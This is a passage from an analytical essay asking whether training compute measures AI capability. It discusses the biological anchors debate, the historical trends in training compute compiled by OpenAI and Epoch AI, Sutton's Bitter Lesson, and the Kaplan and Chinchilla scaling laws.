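Some animals with very different brains have developed similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Shulman and Bostrom also mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. More than one brain design can evidently support flexible learning, although all of them use neurons. Shulman and Bostrom caution that such abilities may not lead any further, just as the methods of chess programs don't easily extend to other tasks.

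Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips are too different to be interchangeable. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this slowness by doing a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another.

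This difference matters because a machine that performs 1,000 operations in sequence can do the work of 1,000 machines that each perform one. The reverse isn't always possible, since some steps need the result of the step before. Some tasks may therefore take a brain an enormous number of operations and a chip only a few. Chips are also precise, while synapses are noisy, so a brain needs many synapses to do one exact sum.

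Yudkowsky concludes that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human's using less computation than the brain does. He may well be right, but his argument shows only that machines needn't use the same amount of computation as brains to do the same work. A defender of the single scale could accept that if the ratio between the two amounts were roughly the same for most tasks, but the argument about sequences of steps suggests that it isn't.

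### Does evolution belong in a brain's account?

If babies inherit useful knowledge, a full account of the computation behind a human brain should include evolution. But adding evolution's 10^41 FLOP to everyone's total would make the 10^24 FLOP from their own lifetime negligible. It would also make humans indistinguishable from other animals. A nematode alive today has as many years of evolution behind it as a person does, so if evolution's total determined intelligence, the two would rank as equally intelligent.

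One could instead divide the 10^41 FLOP equally among all the people who have ever lived, about 100 billion according to Epoch AI. Each person's share would be 10^30 FLOP, still a million times the lifetime figure. However, there is no strong reason to divide the total this way, and every other species should arguably be included too.

Another approach is to estimate how much information a brain inherits from evolution. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, so it can't specify the strength of each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses. Most of that detail must come from growth and learning. But even a short genome may be deep in Bennett's sense, because finding it took a very long search.

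Much of evolution's work also had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point to contests between parasites and immune systems, and to mutations that kept recurring although they had always been lethal. Natural selection also often selects against intelligence when a larger brain needs too much food or delays maturity. An engineer trying to evolve intelligence could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. With Cotra's total, the remaining work would be 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP.

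Cotra's figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that neurons respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution would require simulating a world as well as the brains in it. DeepMind's Go program, for example, needed a simulated board. A world as simple as the video game Minecraft would take about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which is negligible next to the 10^25 for the brains, but a whole planet with realistic weather might take far more than the brains. Shulman and Bostrom think a realistic world is probably unnecessary, and that an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better.

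Sempere's objection matters more for estimating the compute needed to rerun evolution than for measuring optimisation, because the weather wasn't part of the search. Shulman and Bostrom call what a rerun would have to match "cumulative optimization power", but neither the brains' FLOP nor the planet's measures this directly. The search consisted of organisms varying, surviving and reproducing, and nobody has a standard way to convert that into operations.

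### Selection effects

Another problem with reasoning from evolution, raised by Shulman and Bostrom, is that Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. The amount of search that produced human intelligence here might therefore not be enough to do it again. Every evolved civilisation would look back and find that evolution had succeeded, even if only one planet with life in 10^1000 ever produced human-level intelligence.

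If one planet in a million succeeded, and each of the others did as much computation as Earth, the expected computation per success would be 10^47 FLOP. Earth's own total would still be only 10^41 FLOP, so it would greatly underestimate that expected amount.

How seriously to take this depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

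Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be many more observers like us. In the example above, it favours this view by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from developments that our existence didn't require.

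The abilities of octopuses and crows are evidence that learning, memory and tool use aren't extremely hard to evolve, because humans would exist whether or not these animals had become clever. But intelligence could still be hard to evolve in other ways. These animals all inherited a nervous system that may have evolved only once, and that step could have needed enormous luck. No other living species has reached the human level, either, though humans may have prevented this by driving competitors to extinction.

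### Can the totals predict anything?

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that brains, evolution and machines use computation so differently that comparing their totals is useless. He points out that a brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation.

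The energy figures support his point. A brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules over a billion seconds. The training run of 10^26 FLOP in the previous section used about 10^14 joules, or 5,000 times as much, but we can't tell from this ratio which of the two is more intelligent.

In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Biology gives at most one data point about the computing power needed, for a process that had no knowledge. Because knowledge tends to accumulate, he expects estimates based on evolution to be too high.

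In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Moravec replies that evolution is blind, so if it managed with a certain amount of computation, human engineers should manage with a similar amount. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and they didn't.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky takes this to imply that programmers with only the methods of 2006 could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players. He finds that absurd, because the methods behind modern deep learning barely existed in 2006.

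Faster progress would weaken this example. If the computation required fell by a factor of 3 each year, methods from ten years earlier would need about 59,000 times as much, which is easier to believe. However, there may be no feasible amount of computation that could make up for a missing idea, and in that case the two systems can't be compared on the same scale in practice.

Defenders of the anchors mostly claim less than the single-scale view does. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends them as a way to set limits on forecasts. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and gave most of the weight to estimates for a network about as fast as the brain but trained like the artificial networks of 2020. The medians of these estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. They use the brain's speed but don't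 assume that a brain and a machine with the same total computation will be equally intelligent.

Rerunning evolution may well be sufficient to produce intelligence, so the compute it would take can be useful to forecasters as an upper limit. It isn't much use as a measure, because we couldn't use it to work out how intelligent a system trained with 10^30 FLOP would be.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, offers a stronger defence. Progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres, and researchers have been able to describe better algorithms as a multiplier on computation. The paradigm change Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. But this record concerns neural networks of broadly similar design, so it supports using computation to compare one model with its successors and provides little evidence about brains.

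### The anchors and recent models

Machines have now passed the lifetime figure, so the single-scale claim can be tested directly. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 even the small model Qwen3-8B had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs now use more than a hundred times the lifetime figure. The table compares Qwen3-8B with GPT-3 and a person, using Cotra's conversion of 300 billion tokens to about 100 lifetimes of reading.

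| Learner | Experience (lifetimes) | FLOP per second of experience | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 32 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Qwen3-8B has a slightly higher total computation than the person, but it used 12,000 times the experience and about one seven-thousandth of the computation per second. Its training text covers far more subjects than anyone could read about, yet few people would consider it equal to an educated adult overall. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that equal totals mean equal intelligence.

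A defender could argue that the brain's speed is closer to 10^17 FLOP per second, which would raise the human total to 10^26 and put Qwen3-8B well below it. Carlsmith's range includes that figure, but it also includes 10^13, which would put even GPT-3 well above a human. Because the same model can rank above or below a person depending on the estimate used, the comparison is not very informative unless the machine's total is far larger or smaller than the human one.

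Cotra's adjusted figures hold up better, but they are in FLOP and assume 2020 algorithms. Comparing them with recent models requires effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Later data showed a factor of 10.7, the product of about 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and Alexander considers this the main reason her forecast, centred on about 2050, now looks too late.

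Growth of 10.7 times a year for six years after GPT-3 would bring the largest runs to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the adjusted lifetime median of 10^28, yet AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a reason to give the lifetime anchor less weight, though one miss doesn't refute an estimate with such wide uncertainty. The other anchors remain untested. The lowest, at 10^31 FLOP, is still more than one order of magnitude away, and the evolution anchor is more than eleven orders of magnitude away.

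The error over algorithms also affects the single-scale claim. If better methods make computation 3 times as effective each year, a network trained in 2026 would have about 730 times the effective compute of a network of the same general type trained with the same number of operations in 2020.

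## The historical record of training compute

Comparing neural networks with each other instead of with brains avoids the disputed conversion from brain activity to FLOP. Researchers have estimated the training compute of hundreds of systems built since the 1950s, and plotting those estimates over time has become a standard way to show the history of machine learning.

### The first trend lines

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made this kind of chart well known. They attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and tracked compute because it was by far the easiest to measure. They counted the operations used to train a single model. They expected this number to correlate with the power of the best models more closely than chip speeds or data-centre sizes would, but did not test this.

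The 15 systems ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two graphics cards, to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000 in that time, doubling every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown by a factor of about 7.

OpenAI later added results going back to 1959. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The "AI winters", when funding fell sharply, hardly affected the trend.

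### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger sample, with 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three periods. Until about 2010, compute doubled every 21 months. Then deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off, and the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training a few models with about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for this group doubled every ten months.

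The third era is the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI has kept expanding the same database, which held three times as many compute estimates by the 2024 update. The update covers "notable" models, chosen by criteria like those above, and "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

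| Source | Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 12× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
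| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at each date | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other systems of its time. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much. A trend line that ends around AlphaGo Zero, as OpenAI's did, is therefore very steep, while one that starts there is almost flat. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models in 2021 and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

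Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute with the same methods as OpenAI. For the period OpenAI had studied, their 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Their main figure is 5.7 months, and they conclude that either the longer period they studied or their separate treatment of large-scale models is enough to explain the difference.

Their figures also show how much the measured trend depends on where the data are split. Compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after that, but a single line fitted to the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part. The single line is flatter because it has to span a drop between the two periods. The later line starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, a twentieth of the level where the earlier one ends.

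Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and a sister program out of its main frontier trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Frontier growth after 2018 slowed to 4.2 times a year without the two programs, or 3.3 times a year with them. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

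Several researchers doubted that the early pace could last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that shares its title with OpenAI's analysis, concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the trend unsustainable.

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times more than the largest known run. Training compute still grew by a factor of 4 or 5 each year, far faster than Moore's law.

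### Growth since 2020

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated on its dashboard that the training compute of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000 times in total.

As of September 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Compute for the largest runs therefore grew by an average of 4.2 times a year between the two models.

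The factor of 10,000 is larger because it describes a line fitted to the five largest language models at each date, not the ratio between two runs. A run 10,000 times the size of GPT-3's would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4's. Nobody has publicly confirmed a run that large, and by September 2026 Grok 4 had held the record for more than a year. Growth in the largest training runs may have slowed, or companies may have stopped disclosing them.

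According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk said in April 2026 that the Colossus 2 data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Grok 5 had still not come out in early December. We can't work out the training compute from these parameter counts alone.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

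A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each factor had grown since 2018 for models in the top ten by compute.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 14× | 41% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 6× | 27% |
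| Length of the run | 1.53× | 8× | 33% |

Since the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its growth rate. Together they give growth of 3.6 times a year, slightly less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the factors. Chips also did useful work for a slightly larger share of the time each year, but figures for this were available for only 22 models.

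Run length is the factor most likely to stop growing. A long run commits a developer to the chips and methods available at the start, while competitors who start later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and that the computation a dollar buys improves by 1.35, for a combined factor of 4.05. If a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years, then:

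value of the run ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

The first part is the extra computation from running for longer, and the second is the penalty for starting earlier with worse technology. The value is highest when L is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). For a 12-month run ending on the same day, the value would be about 6% lower, and for an 18-month run about 30% lower.

The optimal run length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 12 months if they improve by a factor of 2 a year, and less than 6 months if they improve by a factor of 6. The model also assumes that a developer can't switch to better methods partway through a run. But Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run, so it leaves growing budgets out of this calculation.

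In a separate sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

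### Estimating a training run

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. If they know the model's design and the amount of training data, they can count the operations, which for a language model usually means multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens. Otherwise they can use the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

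Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved, is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

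10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total would be 2.3 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^25 at 50%. If someone knows the hardware and the dates, a wrong guess about utilisation therefore makes little difference on a scale of orders of magnitude.

OpenAI used both methods on AlexNet. Its developers had reported training it for five to six days on two graphics cards, which at 33% utilisation comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations for 90 passes through 1.2 million images gave a figure within 10% of that.

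### Errors in the record

The largest errors come from missing information. Training compute was known for only 44 of 70 notable new models in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI labels each entry in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

The weakest label, "speculative", applies to some of the most important models. For example, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, mainly by comparing it with the company's earlier models and with competitors of the same generation. This estimate could be off by up to a factor of 30 either way, so the true figure could be from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

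When even less is known, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do as well. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. That would be circular, because the estimates are derived from the scores.

Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, so a researcher who doesn't know the number format may use the wrong peak speed when estimating training compute. One medical language model was trained for a week on a single chip, but its developers did not report the format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4. OpenAI and Epoch AI also count low-precision and high-precision operations equally, so even with perfect records, some of the growth in FLOP may come from developers switching to lower precision.

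These errors have a limited effect on the long-run trend because the total growth is large. If the estimates at the end of a 10,000-fold rise were all three times too low, training compute would have grown about 6-fold a year since 2020 instead of 5-fold, and if they were all three times too high, it would have grown about 4-fold.

The choice of models could matter more. A model counts as notable if it sets a record, attracts citations or users, or is historically important. A model that used a lot of compute and achieved nothing is less likely to qualify, so a sample of notable models may make compute look more reliably useful than it is. Epoch AI now also includes any model that cost over a million dollars to develop, which should add some expensive failures, as long as their developers announce them, but not cheap ones.

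### The bitter lesson

The best-known interpretation of this history is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin.

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes a pattern that repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler approach that can use more computation overtakes it. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat those designed around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed similar paths.

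Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as though the available computation were fixed, but much more becomes available soon after a typical project ends. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries through search and learning, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the networks that transformed computer vision, built in the insight that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and labelled the training images. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, so researchers couldn't count on computation continuing to get cheaper.

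Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) that Sutton had neglected data. A Go program can generate any number of games because the rules provide a perfect simulator, but no such simulator exists for the road, so a self-driving car can't be trained on rare accidents in the same way. Welling argued that a system needs more built-in knowledge where data are scarce.

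Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, while performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together these account for roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute, with about three-quarters of it coming from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. Cheaper computation, which Sutton emphasised, explains only a minority of the recent increase, and the rest comes from companies choosing to spend more, which they could stop doing.

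Some of the most influential ideas also needed very little compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main chart and appendices of the 2018 analysis, lists several. One is the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. The largest experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced it used about one twenty-thousandth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero used the same year.

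The transformer supports both sides. People invented it with little computation, as Brooks would expect. But it became so important largely because it kept improving with more data and computation, the property Sutton told researchers to look for.

Sutton's lesson is advice about which methods to choose, and it implies that how much computation helps depends on the method. A program built around hand-written rules might gain almost nothing from a thousand times more compute. So even if Sutton is right, his lesson doesn't make compute a measure of intelligence.

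### What a record of inputs can show

Records of training compute are good evidence of how much compute developers used, how fast that amount grew and when its growth rate changed. They also support forecasts of future runs. Epoch AI found that extrapolating from GPT-3 with fourfold annual growth would have predicted a largest training run of 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

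They are much weaker evidence that compute caused the improvement in AI. Any two series that rise steadily over time are strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Suppose a tree grows by 30 centimetres a year while training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Over any ten years, the correlation between the tree's height and the logarithm of training compute is exactly 1. If each series also fluctuates at random, so that the steady trend accounts for only 90% of its variation, the expected correlation is still about 0.9.

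Compute and capability are clearly related, but each can increase the other, because companies may pay for larger training runs after seeing impressive results. In Epoch AI's account of the years before 2018, developers scaled up after they saw that deep learning gave good results. A growing supply of researchers and money could also have increased both compute and capability.

Better algorithms make it still harder to isolate the effect of compute. Suppose that every year compute grows by a factor of 5, algorithms improve by a factor of 3, and scores on some test rise by 10 points. The scores would fit a theory in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points and algorithms add nothing, but they would fit equally well if each tenfold improvement in algorithms added 21 points and compute added nothing. As long as both grow steadily, more years of data can't settle which theory is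 right.

The largest known training run doesn't always produce a clear leader. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model at the time but wasn't considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. One disappointing model doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

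One way to remove a shared trend is to compare changes instead of levels, and check whether capability rose unusually fast in the years when compute did. In the tree example, the correlation would disappear. But there are only a few years of data on large language models, and a threefold error in one year's compute estimate could easily hide the difference between fourfold and sixfold growth. A cleaner test is to train several models with the same method and data source, varying only the amount of compute.

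## Scaling experiments: what extra compute buys when the method is fixed

Researchers have run many experiments that vary the compute while keeping the method fixed, and they fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. Because they set the compute themselves, better algorithms and rising budgets can't explain why the larger runs do better.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they gave each compute budget the best size of model, the loss followed a power law:

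loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2^20).

This relationship held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Large changes in the network's ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, improved roughly in step with loss on the web text.

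Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. They found that the best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the amount of text as compute^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and for the next two years they made models much larger while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

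### Dividing compute between size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size.

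The best model size grew as compute^0.49, and two other methods of analysis gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute increases tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had misjudged shorter runs by using one schedule for runs of every length. Training usually takes smaller steps towards the end, but under this schedule a short run stopped before its steps had become small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises later studies that found other causes. One study attributed the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues had counted the last layer's computation, and to two training settings that suited some model sizes better than others. Another traced much of it to their leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.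 Keeping the method fixed is difficult because a setting that works well for a large model may work poorly for a small one.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it trains on more text.

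Compute doesn't appear in this formula. It affects loss only through model size (N) and the amount of training text (D), because training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Two runs that use the same compute can therefore have different losses. The experiments show only that compute reduces loss when developers use it for larger models and more fresh text.

### What ten times the compute does to the loss

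The original fit of this formula contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula is:

loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

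The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Adding these to the constant term gives a total loss of about 1.974.

If a developer always divides the budget optimally, the avoidable loss (the part above the constant) falls as compute^(−0.178), where 0.178 is α × β ÷ (α + β). Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of it.

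| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the constant | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than 3%, and each later one lowers it by less. How much that gain matters depends on the value of reducing the remaining error, which the formula doesn't measure.

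*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits much the same data with an exponent of 1/6 and gets almost the same result, a 32% fall in the avoidable loss. The constant is less certain, at 1.69 in the original fit, 1.76 in this one and 1.82 in the corrected one, so nobody knows exactly how much avoidable loss is left.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the same compute would have produced a better model if it had been used to train one about a quarter of the size on about four times as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The standard rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as equal.

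| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with five examples given | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| PIQA, common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It needs only about a quarter as much computation to process each token.

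The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The difference is just over 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. By the same formula, a run that balanced model size and training data better could have matched Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Gopher used.

The comparison isn't a perfect experiment, because Chinchilla also used a different version of the training algorithm, a slightly different mixture of text and a modified way of splitting text into tokens. It used 17% more compute too, but by the formula, that would account for only about a fifth of the difference in avoidable loss. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a cleaner test at 10^21 FLOP, in which a model of the size they recommended (2.8 billion parameters) beat one of the size given by Kaplan and colleagues' law (4.7 billion).

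Gopher and Chinchilla came from the same company, had nearly the same design and were trained on the same collection of text. If compute totals can't show which of the two is more capable, they are unlikely to settle close comparisons between models that have less in common.

### From loss to test scores

Lower loss usually goes with higher test scores, but scores are harder to predict than loss. One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can reduce it by getting better at predicting football reports without improving at chemistry.

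Another problem is that the score on even a single multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the calculation of these scores step by step for five families of models. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct answer, which is closely related to loss. The model then gets the mark only if that probability is higher than the probability of every wrong answer on offer.

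Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong answer 3%. A larger model has learned what kind of answer the question requires, and gives the correct answer 20% and the wrong one 25%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong because the wrong answer is more likely still.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between performance and training compute on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the score also took into account the probabilities of the wrong answers, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer simply as right or wrong weakened the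 relationship further.

Predicting a score therefore means predicting what will happen to the wrong answers as well. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks, so overall performance may be easier to forecast than any particular skill. Their own analysis covers only multiple-choice tests and models with up to 13 billion parameters.

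### Reinforcement learning

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so curves for reinforcement learning have to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

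R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

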